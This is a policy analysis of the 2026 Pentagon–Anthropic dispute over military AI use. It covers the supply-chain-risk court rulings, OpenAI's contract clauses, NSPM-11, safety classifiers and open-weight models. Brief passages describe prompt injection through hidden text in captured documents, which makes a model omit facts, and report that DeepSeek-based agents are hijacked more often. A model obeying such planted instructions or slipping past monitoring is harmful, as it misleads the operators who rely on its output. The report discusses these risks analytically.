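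Several BBC sources, including former officials and contractors, disputed part of Michael's account. They said that the Pentagon was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Michael was speaking on the record but had reason to present the transition as a success, while the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous and may not have known about every recent change. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir had moved Maven's main functions while some teams kept older tools. Michael's 90 percent figure is hard to interpret because he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks.

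The Pentagon's main problem was its dependence on Anthropic. The Pentagon had banned Claude on every cloud, so moving it to Microsoft's or Google's servers would not have helped. But OpenAI's right to choose a cloud helped it become a replacement, because it could offer its models on the Amazon cloud that had hosted Claude. Without that right, the Pentagon might have had to connect Maven to Azure or choose a different developer. Google and xAI would still have been options, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft did not bind them.

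The Pentagon changed the models inside Maven but kept Palantir's platform throughout. An integrator that supports several models can make it easier for an agency to leave one developer, but the agency then depends more on the integrator. Buying more models for Maven protected the Pentagon against another dispute like the one with Anthropic, but not against a similar dispute with Palantir.

It is also unclear whether the replacements are as good. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters before the move that they considered Claude better than the alternatives, according to KSL. In September Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He gave no test results, and models change so quickly that both judgments may have been right at the time.

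Having several suppliers protects an agency only if more than one of them can do the job. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, despite the administration's attempt to ban the company from government work. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees had also used Mythos throughout the dispute. If these accounts are correct, some officials thought no approved model could replace it for that work.

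## Who controls a model that an agency depends on

The Pentagon dropped Claude because it could not agree with Anthropic on who decides what the military may do with a model. Other suppliers have since taken over most of Claude's work, but they also train their models to refuse some requests, so the same disagreement could arise with them.

### Three positions

The Trump administration thinks elected leaders and the commanders who answer to them should decide how a model is used, as long as the use is lawful. It therefore wants contracts to allow "all lawful purposes", with no exceptions chosen by the supplier. The White House attributes public trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" in NSPM-11, its June memorandum on national security AI. Emil Michael of the Pentagon wrote in September that troops could rest easier because "no private company will insert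 their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Anthropic and OpenAI accept most military work but want to exclude a few uses. Anthropic holds that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. OpenAI has the same two limits, and a third on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also wants to keep its safety stack, which is the filters, monitors and model training it uses to limit what its models do. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Google and xAI accepted the "all lawful use" clause and removed some of their models' restrictions.

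Civil liberties groups and other critics doubt that either company contracts or current law will protect the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the administration "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Other groups supported Anthropic in court. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology backed its request for emergency relief in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). FIRE (2026), a free speech group, joined others in arguing that upholding Anthropic's First Amendment rights would protect all Americans. A group can think the government punished Anthropic unfairly and still not want to rely on the company to protect people's privacy.

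The administration has a fair point that nobody elected the heads of AI companies. But a supplier that refuses a use does not stop the government from buying another model, and the Pentagon eventually bought one. The critics' best reply is that "lawful" uses include more than many people would expect, such as some uses of personal data that agencies buy from commercial brokers.

### How the dispute developed

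The military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). When the Pentagon later asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic refused two, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Semafor reports that Anthropic's leaders also worried that the military might use models where the technology was unreliable.

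The two sides also disagreed about whether the existing contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. An Anthropic executive raised concerns about this use. That caused "alarm" at the Pentagon and the prime contractor that supplied Claude, which both feared that Anthropic might "cause their software to stop working", according to the appeals court's opinion, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*. A commander who depends on a model might reasonably want to know whether its supplier could switch it off, even though raising a concern is not a threat to do so.

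On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that they were removing Anthropic from the government's supply chain. In a formal decision on 3 March, Hegseth found that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk" and that no "less intrusive measures" were reasonably available, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

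Michael has since given a broader reason for the designation. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms of service barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Accounts of both court cases describe only the two refused uses. Michael may have meant Anthropic's standard terms for ordinary customers, or he may have been speaking loosely. The court accounts are the better guide to the dispute because each side could challenge the other's version.

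### One company, two laws

The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. One of the laws is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| | Title 10, section 3252 | FASCSA (Title 41, section 4713) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" that might engage in sabotage or subversion | "Any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it |
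| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First decision | 26 March: injunction in Anthropic's favour | 8 April: refusal to suspend the designation |
| Main decision | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Status in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco reviewed the designation, along with the government's orders that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's products and that defence contractors do no business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin called the government's evidence for these actions "slim". She ruled that Anthropic had enforced its contract restrictions in good faith and so was not an adversary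 engaged in sabotage. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

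In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude within the meaning of FASCSA when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks. They read the statute as concerned with what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever its motive. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that officials could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The majority also rejected the free speech claim, because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential.

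The judges had weaker evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, which Anthropic later resolved.

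Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic, an American company, had built its restrictions openly. Under the majority's ruling, she wrote, a contractor would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

The text of FASCSA gives the majority some support, because the words "any person" and "manipulate" don't require a hostile motive. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so by the same reasoning OpenAI manipulates ChatGPT. The main difference is that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's restrictions. The Secretary still has to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. The Pentagon could have cancelled Anthropic's contract, but that alone would not have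 stopped contractors from using Claude in military systems. A narrower order covering those systems might have been enough.

The courts considered different bans, which helps reconcile their free speech findings. Lin was considering a ban that covered unrelated business with Anthropic. That is hard to explain as a decision about which software the military should buy, so Lin had more reason to suspect punishment. The D.C. Circuit was considering a ban limited to the department's systems and the contractors who work on them.

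On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case decided in September. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive.

A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the petition. Hegseth had announced his decision four days before making the formal finding, which they called "the hallmark of pretext", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that companies would hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation. Several, including Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, had served in Democratic administrations, but the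 group also included officials from Republican ones.

Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later the petition was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, but the dissent and the conflicting California decision give the judges further reasons to rehear the case. Until they do, contractors have to treat the FASCSA order as binding, despite the California decision.

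### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic. It published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added new surveillance terms on 2 March. The company claims the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The table lists the published clauses and how much each adds to existing rules.

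| Published clause | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | This is mainly a permission. The protocols might limit it, but the extracts don't identify them |
| The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Little, because it covers only cases where human control is already required |
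| The system will not make other high-stakes decisions where the same rules require human approval | Little, for the same reason |
| Autonomous systems must pass the tests in a Pentagon directive of January 2023 | Possibly something, if the date preserves those tests after officials change the directive |
| Intelligence work with private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment and named surveillance laws | Nothing beyond a contractual duty to obey the law |
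| No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | Little, because almost any legal procedure could count as a constraint |
| No domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit | Nothing substantial. The Act already limits military involvement in law enforcement |
| Added in March: no intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with data bought commercially | The clearest new limit |

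OpenAI's stated red lines are simpler than these clauses. The company says it permits no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", but the contract bans this only where some other rule requires human control. If the Pentagon decided that a type of drone no longer needed a human to approve its targets, the published clause would not stop it from using OpenAI's model to direct those drones.

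OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this best for the testing requirement, which cites a directive by its date, but the clause about human control has no date. A part of the contract that OpenAI has not published may fix all the rules as they stood in February. Whether the rules are fixed matters because the White House ordered the Pentagon to update that same directive by early September.

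The March amendment also restricts the use of personal data bought from brokers. The original clause mentioned only "private information", which left room for the military to use such data, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Under the new terms, for example, an office can't use the model to deliberately track an American activist from home to work and to meetings, even with phone-app location records it bought legally.

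The word "intentionally" leaves harder cases unresolved. Suppose instead that the office wants to find foreign spies and asks the model to list everyone whose phone was at a consulate in Chicago. Most of the people on the list may be American. Officials could say they were looking for foreigners and collected the rest incidentally. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that this caveat was "the get out of jail free card". A narrower definition of "intentionally" elsewhere in the contract would partly address the objection.

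OpenAI also says the department "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. The contract language that OpenAI quotes does not include this promise, so the public cannot confirm that it is in the contract unless the clause is published. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept he did not believe the contract contained it, because such a restriction would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent work such as intelligence analysis for the war with Iran. Carson is not a neutral critic, since he co-founded a political group that is partly funded by Anthropic.

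### What cloud-only deployment adds

OpenAI will run its models only on cloud servers, not on "edge devices" (computers inside equipment such as drones). It argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model on the weapon itself.

Cloud-only deployment makes it harder to use a model in some autonomous weapons, especially near an enemy who jams signals. A drone that has lost its radio link can't send pictures to a distant server and wait for an answer, and large models are often too big and too slow to run on a small aircraft. But a weapon with a working link could use a model in the cloud. The model could also pick targets from satellite images and pass the list to other software that launches the weapons. Other safeguards have to cover these cases.

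Cloud deployment also lets OpenAI run its own filters. Its safety stack includes classifiers, smaller programs that screen requests and answers for forbidden uses. OpenAI says that running and updating these classifiers will let it "independently verify" that the military respects its red lines, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances will be involved. It also says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack and could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

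Verification will be difficult, however, because a classifier can check only the text or images that go through the model. If an analyst pastes in a list of phone numbers without explanation, the classifier may not be able to determine whether they belong to foreign soldiers or American journalists. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask, but only if they see the request and have permission to learn about the operation.

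A developer may know little about how an agency uses its model. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used Claude in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI may have negotiated better access, but its description of the agreement doesn't establish what its staff can see.

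### What NSPM-11 requires

NSPM-11 came three months after OpenAI's agreement. Section 2(c) of the memorandum requires officials to use "contractual clauses or other means" to ensure that no company has the capability to block, "disable or degrade, or materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" any system that a mission depends on.

The wording covers what a company could do, even if it never does it. A contract can forbid a company to switch off a model, but a company that still has the password can still do so. Officials who took the wording literally would want control of the servers as well as a promise. The reference to contractual clauses suggests that the White House would often accept the promise alone.

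The grammar also leaves unclear whether "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies only to modifying a system or also to disabling it and blocking its use. If it applies only to modifying, officials could approve a filter update but could not leave the company able to block any lawful use. If it applies to all three, they could agree to OpenAI's filters in advance and still comply. The memorandum doesn't define "materially modify", so officials have to decide which changes are large enough to need approval.

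Section 2(d) of the memorandum bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance, to censor free speech or to embed ideological bias. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for enforcing this. Under section 7, no one can sue the government on the basis of the memorandum, so someone who thinks an agency has spied on them would have to sue under another law. That clause supports EPIC's complaint, though presidents usually include one like it in their orders.

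Section 3 requires officials, as far as the law allows, to order the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policies in section 2. They can terminate for default, because the supplier broke the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also applies to subcontractors. Supplying Claude to the Pentagon through a prime contractor, as Anthropic did, would therefore not have protected the company.

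Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, for purposes such as testing, sharing intelligence about threats or other critical missions. They must report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. An agency could use a waiver to keep using a model such as Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws, even if it had to end its other contracts with the company. Even with a waiver, the Pentagon would have to deal with Hegseth's separate order under FASCSA.

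The White House also wanted a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and a classified annex, within 90 days. These documents may define what counts as a material modification, but outsiders could not read the annex unless the government declassified it.

### An urgent filter update

Suppose a military headquarters is planning to rescue hostages and uses an OpenAI model in a classified cloud region to summarise 10,000 captured documents and messages an hour. While monitoring its public service, OpenAI discovers that hidden text in a document can make the model leave important facts out of a summary. It writes a filter that blocks suspicious documents. In tests, the filter blocks one harmless document in 200. At the headquarters that would be 50 an hour, and one of them might mention where the hostages are.

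If nobody installs the filter, an enemy who knows the trick can hide information from the planners. OpenAI would want to install it immediately, and its published account of the agreement suggests it may. Under NSPM-11, officials should first know about and approve any material change. A filter that blocks 50 harmless documents an hour seems like a material change during a rescue, but it might not be one for an office that summarises maintenance reports.

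The cloud's isolation solves part of the problem, because the government can require whoever brings in an update to get approval. But if that person is a cleared OpenAI engineer with authority to change the filters, the company could still alter the system without the commander's knowledge.

A contract could deal with most updates of this kind in advance by listing small changes that need no further approval. For an urgent change, the filter could at first flag suspicious documents without blocking them, and the commander could turn the filter off. The planners would then see all 10,000 documents and know that about 50 of the flagged ones were probably harmless. This arrangement would let OpenAI protect its customer while the government kept control, and it works because both sides want accurate summaries.

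It does not work when OpenAI and the Pentagon disagree about the purpose. Suppose OpenAI learns of the consulate search in Chicago, decides that it breaks the surveillance clause, and writes a filter to block similar searches. The Pentagon considers the search lawful and refuses to approve the filter. If the Pentagon's refusal is final, OpenAI doesn't have full discretion over its safety stack. If OpenAI can install the filter anyway, a company can block a use that officials consider lawful, which is what NSPM-11 was written to stop.

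OpenAI could argue that the Pentagon already approved such updates when it signed the contract in February. The argument is reasonable if the contract has a clause about updates, but weaker if the clause covers only technical faults. The memorandum also binds officials, not OpenAI, and doesn't change existing contracts, so the Pentagon would have to negotiate a change or end the agreement. A single disputed filter would hardly be a repeated pattern of conduct, although the Pentagon could probably find another ground for ending the agreement.

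OpenAI's right to terminate is also an awkward remedy, because ending the contract over a real violation could leave the headquarters without its model in the middle of the rescue. The Pentagon would presumably insist on continued service for some period, and OpenAI might agree in order to avoid endangering the hostages. It would then be running a model for a customer it believed had broken the rules. An agency that ran an open-weight model on its own servers would avoid this dispute but lose the supplier's help with the hidden text.

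### What the released contracts show

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of Pentagon contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Biddle published his findings in September 2026. The documents are the best public evidence of how the contracts divide control of the models between the Pentagon and the companies, but the government blacked out much of the text.

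The government blacked out all the text under the heading "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amendment of 27 February. That section may specify who can change a filter and how quickly. The heading supports OpenAI's claim that it negotiated some form of oversight, but the section could equally describe the Pentagon's oversight of OpenAI. The visible text does not resolve the rescue example.

The same amendment confirms that OpenAI engineers will work inside the military and help staff use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each part of the world. These engineers might notice misuse that a classifier would miss. But their job is to help the same people they would have to report, and an engineer who often objected might soon become unwelcome.

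The documents the government released from Google and xAI contain no oversight section. This is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight terms, because in September The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks. It is consistent with Semafor's report that both companies removed some of their models' restrictions.

The Intercept also found a clause in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The clause appears in a contract version numbered P00003. In a separate document signed on 6 February, OpenAI and the government agreed to an expanded P00003. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that the clause comes from a draft and is not in the final contract (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

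The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this version was the signed one. Hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Large document releases do sometimes contain mistakes, but the only way to check the denials is to read the signed version.

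OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language and removed it after the company objected. So even if the denials are true, it is fairly clear that in early 2026 the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused its requests, and that OpenAI had enough bargaining power to reject at least that wording. OpenAI may have less now that the Pentagon has several suppliers and a court ruling under which trained refusals can count as a supply chain risk.

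Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told Biddle that the documents cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits, because the companies had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" before announcing their red lines. The term is broad enough to include software that schedules aircraft repairs, so the contracts don't prove that anyone broke a promise about weapons, but they make the missing definitions more important. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped The Intercept with its lawsuit, argues that the public should know what constraints the department works under. The government could release the rules for approving updates without revealing which operations use the model.

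## Open-weight models inside national security agencies

An agency that runs open weights on its own servers doesn't have to negotiate with a developer over filters and updates. When the Pentagon announced its May 2026 agreements with eight companies for classified networks, Emil Michael described open source as "a new effort here at the department", Breaking Defense reported. Two of the companies, Nvidia and Reflection AI, joined mainly as suppliers of open models.

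### Why an agency would hold its own copy

Soldiers can lose their connection to a distant server when they most need it, because an enemy may jam the signal or destroy the data centre. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason to run models on equipment in the field.

A model's size limits where an agency can run it. Compressed to half a byte per weight, a model with 30 billion weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop, which a patrol could carry. At the same compression, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion weights, takes up about 275 gigabytes and needs a server, which would suit an isolated data centre or perhaps a large ship.

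Agencies can also alter a model if they have its weights. A bomb disposal team has little use for a model that refuses to discuss explosives, but its technicians can train the model not to refuse. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source AI technologies" and let them customise models where a standard commercial product doesn't suit the mission. Agencies can share a permissively licensed model with one another without asking its developer, which should help with the model exchanges that the memorandum orders.

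Finally, the developer can't withdraw a downloaded copy. For the developer, this meets NSPM-11's demand that no company be able to disable a model the military depends on, though the company that runs the servers may still be able to switch them off. An agency could get the same control over a closed model if it found a developer willing to sell it a private copy of the weights with full rights to alter them. Reflection's chief executive therefore overstates the case in claiming that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*).

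### Nemotron and Palantir's engine

Nvidia's agreement with the Pentagon covers Nemotron, its family of open models, which TechSpot describes as designed for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. For parts of the family, Nvidia has published training data and methods as well as weights, so an agency can check more about how those models were made than it can with most open-weight models.

On 30 June Palantir announced an "intelligent engine" that runs Nemotron for US agencies. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as a way for agencies to deploy and control open models in sovereign environments. According to *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026), agencies can train the models on their own data in isolated systems and keep the resulting weights. The announcement shows that Palantir offers the product,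 but an agency reporting that it uses the product would be stronger evidence of adoption.

An agency that accepts this offer would own its model but might still depend on Palantir's software to run it. It would also have to guard the new weights as closely as the files it trained them on.

Military offices can also use some open-weight models through Amazon's GovCloud, much as they would a closed model, without running any servers themselves. The authorizations Amazon gained in June for controlled unclassified work there also covered Nemotron and gpt-oss models.

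### Reflection AI signed before releasing a model

Reflection, a startup founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, had not released any model when it reached its agreement with the Pentagon. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* suggested that the Pentagon might get private test versions. Later in May, Reflection agreed to supply models to the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, which would customise them for their own data, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Some of these laboratories design nuclear weapons, and NSPM-11 orders the Energy Department to use the Genesis Mission, its AI research programme, for national security work too.

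Reflection has since released a model, Beam, which it announced on 5 October. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, reported the publication of the weights on 16 October. Neither Reflection nor the Pentagon appears to have announced that Beam is running on a classified network.

Beam has 501 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Reflection claims that it matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning with a third to a quarter of the computing. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) explains that the company estimated computing by multiplying the number of active weights by two and then by the average number of tokens in an answer. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active weights, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*, so Beam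 needs a little over half as much computing per token. For Reflection's figure to hold, Beam's answers must also have been about half as long. The formula leaves out the computing needed to read the prompt, which could matter a great deal to an analyst who feeds in thousands of documents.

### gpt-oss in military hands

*OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (CSET, 2025) describes a November 2025 WIRED report that the US military and its contractors were strongly interested in gpt-oss because they saw it as a way to get secure AI that works offline. The best-documented result is EdgeRunner 20B. FitzGerald and colleagues at the company EdgeRunner AI built it by fine-tuning the smaller gpt-oss model on 1.6 million questions and answers that other AI models had generated from military documents and websites. The company's software runs models on equipment from local servers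 to ordinary laptops and phones.

The researchers claim their model is as good as GPT-5 at military tasks. The table compares how many errors the two models made at the same reasoning effort setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. The high-effort percentages are calculated from the relative error rates the researchers published.

| Subject | Questions | EdgeRunner's errors, medium effort | EdgeRunner's errors, high effort |
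| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infantry and other combat arms | 180 | 27% fewer (not significant) | 35% fewer |
| Battlefield medicine | 446 | 32% more (not significant) | 69% more |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more (not significant) | 9% fewer (not significant) |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | 5% fewer |

FitzGerald and colleagues count a difference that isn't statistically significant as a tie. With only 142 questions on cyber operations, a large difference in ability could easily be counted as a tie. The medical result is the most worrying, because a medic who has lost their connection might rely on the model and would get clearly worse answers than GPT-5 gives at its high setting.

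The tests may also have favoured EdgeRunner. The company produced three of the four test sets with a version of the process that generated its training data, although army officers checked the questions and the researchers removed close duplicates. GPT-5 apparently had to answer from memory, whereas a real user could let it search the manuals. The company keeps the questions secret but invites US service members and civil servants to audit them. The results are decent evidence that a small model can learn military doctrine, but weak evidence that it can replace a frontier model in the field. They also don't show how many units use EdgeRunner's model.

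### What the licences permit

OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the model without paying. The licence doesn't exclude military use, and OpenAI can't revoke it over how someone uses the model. People who redistribute the model have to include the licence and mark the files they changed. In a short usage policy, OpenAI also asks users to obey the law. Any military can therefore use gpt-oss on roughly the terms that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic for Claude. Reflection also chose Apache 2.0 for Beam.

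Nvidia releases Nemotron under its own licences, which vary between models but generally allow commercial use and modification, and don't single out military users. Under the Nvidia Open Model License, which covers some of the models, a user who disables a model's safety guardrails without a suitable replacement loses the right to use it. The bomb disposal team would have to check for this term before training away refusals. The Llama Nemotron models also carry Meta's terms, because Nvidia built them from Meta's Llama. An allied defence ministry would need to read those terms closely, since Meta has restricted military use less for the United States than for other countries.

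### What the agency takes on

The first drawback is usually weaker performance, and it is greater for US agencies because they can't freely choose the best open models, which are Chinese. Help Net Security reports that Beam scored 80.1 on a test of command-line work, compared with 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 90.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On a harder programming test, Beam scored 44.4, almost 30 points behind DeepSeek's model. An office that only summarizes maintenance reports may never notice the difference, but one that looks for flaws in enemy software probably would.

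The agency also has to do its own monitoring for misuse. If an analyst uses a model to look up a former partner, a developer that hosts the model might notice, but with open weights nobody will unless the agency has kept logs and assigned someone to read them. NSPM-11 makes commanders responsible for lawful use and requires systems that officials can monitor and correct, so an agency that skipped the monitoring would breach the memorandum. A critic could still object that the agency would be checking its own conduct.

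If researchers find a flaw in Nemotron, Nvidia can publish a better version, but the agency has to hear about it, install it and repeat its own fine-tuning. The agency could pay Nvidia, Palantir or another contractor to do this work. It would then depend on a supplier again, but that supplier would be easier to replace because others can work on the same weights.

Agencies may also have less contractual protection with open-weight models. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) tells federal agencies to require ideological neutrality when they buy language models. It exempts models that agencies get under a free open-source licence, presumably because there may be no seller to bind, but advises agencies to check those models themselves before use.

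### Cloud-only limits and downloadable weights

OpenAI's contract relies partly on cloud-only deployment to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons. Anyone can install gpt-oss on a device, so by OpenAI's own reasoning, that model lacks one of the safeguards against such use.

OpenAI doesn't breach anything when a military unit downloads gpt-oss, because the contract covers the system that OpenAI supplies, and gpt-oss is a different product under a different licence. But the company's red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons cover all "OpenAI technology", which is more than it can enforce. An office that wanted to track an American activist could run the search on gpt-oss without OpenAI's classifiers or its cleared engineers, and only the law and the Pentagon's own rules would constrain it.

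The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applies whichever model a weapon uses. OpenAI says its contract holds the military to the rules as they stood in February, but this covers only the contracted system. When the military uses gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, it has to follow only the directive's current version.

The release of gpt-oss doesn't mean that anyone can build a good autonomous weapon with it. The model handles only text, so it can't process images from a drone's camera. Another program would have to identify the objects and describe them in words for gpt-oss to choose among. A smaller program built for the purpose would probably be faster and more reliable. Knowledge of infantry doctrine, which EdgeRunner's model has, also does little to help a system distinguish a soldier from a farmer in poor light.

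Withholding gpt-oss would do little today to prevent someone from building a weapon with an open model, because better models for that purpose are available. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, released in April 2026, accepts images and video and has about 30 billion weights.

The difference in capability between gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed models is only partly reassuring. It makes gpt-oss less attractive to weapon designers, but a weapon that did rely on it would make more mistakes than one with a stronger model. The difference could also shrink. If OpenAI released the weights of a small model that understood video as well as its current closed models do, its cloud-only rule would protect against much less. Cloud-only deployment limits how the Pentagon can use OpenAI's best models, but the company shouldn't present it as a limit on all its technology.

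### The ban on Chinese models

Congress restricted Chinese models in the defence authorization act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI from DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer, and barred contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, according to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. Section 6604 orders intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, Legis1 reports.

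The Pentagon's ban extends beyond DeepSeek, but summaries differ on how far. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes it as covering systems from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, which would include Qwen, Kimi and GLM. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* describes it as covering other companies that are on specific lists or subject to foreign influence. The law firm Freshfields thinks the ban is aimed mainly at DeepSeek and its affiliates, but that contractors need to check the origins and ownership of any AI they use. Given this uncertainty, a cautious contractor would avoid all Chinese models.

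Downloading the weights doesn't seem to avoid the ban, because the ban depends on who developed the model, not where it runs. American models built on Chinese ones are harder to classify. The Manhattan Institute notes that these include some of the largest American open releases of 2026. If a contractor fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen and gives it an American name, officials could reasonably treat the result as Chinese, because Alibaba did most of the training.

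The *No Adversarial AI Act*, a June 2025 bill in the US Congress, would have a federal council list AI from foreign adversaries to protect the whole government from it, not just defence and intelligence agencies.

### How good the evidence is

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in 2025 that agents running on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to the Manhattan Institute. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. This is a serious weakness for an agency that wants a model to sort captured documents, because the enemy wrote them. Running the model offline doesn't prevent hijacking.

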